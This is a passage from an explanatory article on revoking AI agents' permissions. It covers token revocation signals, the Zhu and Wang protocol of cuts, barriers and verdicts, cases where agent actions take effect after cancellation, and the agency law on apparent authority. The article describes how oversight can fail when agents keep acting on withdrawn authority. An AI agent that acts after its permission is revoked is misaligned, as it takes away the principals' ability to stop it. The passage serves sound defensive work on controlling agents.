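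Because the notices end access, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in programs that support the system. It says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. That holds as long as the notices arrive, but if one got lost, a 28-hour token could allow far more damage than the one-hour token it replaced.

The signals also work better for ending access than for narrowing it. If an administrator removes a user from a group or changes an access policy, the change can take up to a day to reach every service. Microsoft suggests revoking all the user's refresh tokens, which forces a new sign-in under the new policy.

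Agents often run under their own identity instead of a person's. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* extends the signals to these identities. A blocked program loses its session and has to authenticate again. But it can do that without a person if it still has a valid secret, so the administrator also has to disable the identity or remove the secret.

None of this affects the 9:10 order. CAEP's eight event types cover sessions, credentials, devices and risk levels, and none is a request for the receiver to cancel work left over from a session.

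### What can outlast the credential

An agent can leave behind more than a queued order. It may have set a timer, asked a supplier to call back when a product returns to stock, reserved goods, or obtained a narrower token for a second agent. Zhou and Zhang add that the second agent can keep working after the first changes its plan, and that copied data can remain available after access to the original ends. For example, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's stolen tokens, the thief still had the passwords and keys in the records they had already copied.

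Cancelling the agent's run doesn't reliably stop the effects either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in widely used agent frameworks, an action could still take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. In MCP and A2A, two common protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to carry out.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) look for more than an invalid token or a stopped program. They want to establish that the old permission can no longer have any effect and that every action accepted in the meantime is on record. Their protocol has three parts and ends in a verdict.

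### A cut, barriers and a list of messages

A ledger records each grantor's permission with a version number. To revoke version 1, the ledger retires it and advances the number to 2 in a single, irreversible step. From then on, nobody can issue, widen or pass on authority under version 1. The same step finalizes two lists: the services that could still act on the old permission, and the messages already in transit between them.

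The cut alone doesn't stop an agent that already holds the old authority. Each service on the list must also install its own barrier, after which it refuses any action that relies on version 1. Between the cut and the barrier, a service can still accept such an action, but it must later issue a signed receipt for it. Each service uses only its own log to check whether an action came before or after its barrier, so the services don't need synchronized clocks.

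**The messages.** Suppose the office orders through a purchasing service that forwards its orders to Northside. The purchasing service reports that nothing is waiting, because it has just sent an order. Northside also reports that nothing is waiting, because the order hasn't arrived. Both reports are true, and 20 boxes are still on order. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique number, and each one must end in one of three ways: a listed service accepts it, a barrier rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. The accounts balance only if

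messages sent = messages on the list fixed at the cut = messages with a recorded outcome

The comparison uses the individual numbers and not just the totals, since one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total correct.

In the office's case, the ledger might record the cut at 9:20, and Northside might install its barrier at 9:23. If the purchasing service sent an order at 9:19, Northside would accept it if it arrived at 9:22 but reject it if it arrived at 9:24. The office could therefore owe money for an order that Northside accepted two minutes after the revocation, and the protocol would treat that as correct as long as there is a receipt.

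Whether the order waiting for the warehouse at noon ships depends on when Northside last checks the permission. If the warehouse program checks it again before shipping, the barrier stops the order. If Northside last checked it when accepting the order at 9:10, the protocol records the order as already committed, and the paper ships. Zhu and Wang treat undoing such an order as a separate job that needs its own authorization.

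Once the services have reported, a verifier gives one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | In the paper example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every barrier is in place, and every relevant action and message is accounted for | Northside has refused or recorded every order under the old permission |
| Not quiescent | Something can still act on the old permission, or has done so after a barrier | The purchasing service holds a draft order that it could still send |
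| Indeterminate | The evidence is missing or contradictory | One supplier takes orders by email and has no way to report what it has accepted |

If the verifier finds a live draft order at one service and gets no information from another, it returns "not quiescent", because one live order is enough for that verdict. Waiting alone never improves a verdict, so if a supplier hasn't answered after a week, the result is still "indeterminate", whereas an ordinary program might treat the silence as success.

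A service that offers no way to query it, no barrier, no enforced expiry and no final receipt can't be certified. If only one of two such suppliers had an order waiting, no software at the office could tell which one. Many of the services an office uses are probably like this today.

### Why deleting everything downstream is also wrong

Stopping every program that ever worked under the old permission can also interrupt work for other grantors. In Zhu and Wang's main example, a single worker program acts for two grantors, whom we can take to be the office and a print shop next door. Under the office's permission, the worker has a message in a queue and a reservation at a supplier. The office then receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes its token and sees its own program exit, but the worker can still turn the reservation into an order.

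Deleting the worker would stop the office's order, but it would also stop the print shop's work, which the office has no right to end. Leaving the worker running and changing nothing else is also wrong, because it could finish the order and appear legitimate while the print shop's permission is still valid.

The protocol lets work continue only if the print shop's current permission is sufficient without the office's. The worker must then explicitly switch to that permission, and only for the rest of the same task. The system makes a new authorization decision and issues a single-use receipt. A job that needed both permissions, such as a joint order requiring both businesses' approval, must stop when either business withdraws its permission.

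*VERA* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across several companies, similarly requires a revocation to name the withdrawn link between a grantor and an agent. An agent with another valid grantor stays active, while one that has lost its last grantor must stop, even if it runs at a different company. The system must evaluate simultaneous revocations together. If the office and the print shop withdraw at the same moment and the system checks each withdrawal separately, it will find each time that the worker still has one valid grantor, although none is left.

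### How well does the protocol work?

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the ledger and ran 17 test cases. In the most informative ones, a worker process scheduled an action, confirmed that it had received a cancellation, and then tried the action anyway. The tests differed in what the system did in between.

| What the system did | Runs | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
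| Made the cut but installed no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Made the cut and installed a barrier | 2 | Rejected both times |
| The same, then restarted from its saved records | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a process that had loaded its records before the cut | 1 | Rejected |

Because the worker had scheduled the action before the system intervened, the comparison shows that the barrier caused the rejection. The last row matters because a program using its old copy of the records might still treat the permission as valid. In two other cases, where a service was opaque or lacked a barrier, the verdict was correctly "indeterminate".

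All 17 cases had the expected outcome. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately corrupted. They had recalculated the hashes in the corrupted records, so the checker had to detect errors in the events themselves, such as a message recorded as sent after the cut.

These results show that the software follows its own rules. Zhu and Wang wrote the test suite and chose the expected outcomes, and no outside provider took part. The "actions" were entries in a local file, not real orders or payments. The tests therefore don't show whether a supplier could install such a barrier at reasonable cost, or how often late actions occur in practice.

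The researchers also prove that the verdict "quiescent" is never wrong if certain assumptions hold. For an office, the hardest assumption to meet is that the list fixed at the cut includes every service that could act on the old permission. If the agent had also been buying through a discount site missing from the list, the verdict could be "quiescent" while an order there was still waiting.

### Revoking a task or an agent

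People who want an agent to stop a task rarely think about individual tokens. Chen and colleagues give the example of a picnic, where they want Alice to be able to say "Cancel the picnic planning" and end every permission and pending action for it while her assistant's other work continues. RFC 7009 revokes one token at a time and does not define tasks. An application would have to keep its own record of which tokens belong to which task, and there is no standard for that record. McGuinness's missions would provide such a record at a single authorization server, since every token there refers to an approved task.

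Sometimes the grantor wants to revoke permissions for much more than one task. When Bob sells his house, he needs to end his home hub's access to every light, lock and thermostat in a single step. OAuth has no standard command for that either, so he depends on whatever each service offers. Until he has revoked access at every service, he could still unlock the new owner's front door.

If the office's assistant has separate credentials for each job, the manager can revoke only the one for ordering paper, which is enough when those orders are the only problem. But if somebody may have hijacked the assistant, revoking only that credential could leave the attacker with access to the mailbox, so the manager should revoke every credential the assistant holds.

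### Stopping halfway through a task

A revocation can also leave a task half done. Suppose a delivery is late, so the agent cancels that order to buy from Northside instead, but the manager revokes its permission before it places the new order. The office now has neither order, and the agent no longer has the authority to place the new one. Somebody has almost two weeks to notice if nine boxes are left, but if only one is left, the office may run out, at the $500 cost assumed earlier.

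The right time to stop the agent therefore depends on the reason for stopping it. If the office is changing suppliers, it can refuse new tasks and let the agent finish the current one, with a deadline in case it never does. If the manager suspects that somebody else controls the agent, it is better to stop it at once, even if an order of paper goes missing.

The manager could also leave the agent with permission only to cancel orders. The agent could then withdraw the order in Northside's queue before noon but couldn't buy anything. This works better when the agent has made a mistake than when it is under attack, since an attacker could use the remaining permission to cancel orders the office needs. If the agent is under attack, a person should go through the open orders instead.

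A mistaken revocation also keeps blocking access for a while after an administrator reverses it. When an administrator disables an account and then enables it again, Microsoft says access typically returns after 15 minutes for its file-sharing and chat services and after 35 to 40 minutes for email.

### When can a supplier hold the office to the order?

Even after a complete technical shutdown, the principal may have to pay for the paper. Under agency law, an agent can bind the principal through apparent authority as well as the actual authority described earlier. Apparent authority depends on what the outsider reasonably believes. According to H2O, an open platform for legal textbooks, that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did.

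Under section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this section to explain why a principal can remain bound to outsiders who deal in good faith and without notice of the change. It also cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a husband had let his wife buy goods on credit from a tradesman. The husband then lost his mental capacity, but the tradesman didn't know this and she kept buying from him. After the husband recovered, he had to pay for what she had bought.

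The rule puts the burden on the person who can most easily prevent the loss. If a manager dismisses an employee whose orders a supplier has filled for a year, the manager can tell the supplier with a phone call, but the supplier can't see the dismissal for itself. The supplier loses this protection once it learns enough that it can no longer reasonably believe the employee is authorized to place orders.

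If the paper agent were a human employee, the rule would treat the office's orders differently depending on when the employee placed them and what Northside had been told:

- The employee had actual authority at 9:10, so the office owes for that order. Revocation doesn't work backward, though Northside may agree to cancel.
- By 9:40, the manager had removed the employee's access on Northside's own website. Northside would have trouble arguing that it reasonably believed in the employee's authority just because its ordering service hadn't yet heard from its website.
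- If the manager had only told the employee to stop, without telling Northside, the office would probably owe for the 9:40 order as well.

A computer program can't legally be an agent, so section 3.11 doesn't strictly cover the paper agent. A court might instead treat the program's orders as the office's own. A supplier that didn't know about the revocation would then have at least as good a claim, because the order came from the office's account with a credential the office had approved.

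The office should therefore tell every supplier when it ends the agent's permission, and keep proof of when it told them. Switching the agent off at the office gives the suppliers no notice. A signed, timestamped CAEP notice could be useful evidence, though a court would have to decide whether a message that only a computer has read counts as telling the supplier. The office can't notify a seller it has never heard of, but that seller has a weaker claim to apparent authority, because it would have to point to something the office did that made the agent's authority believable.
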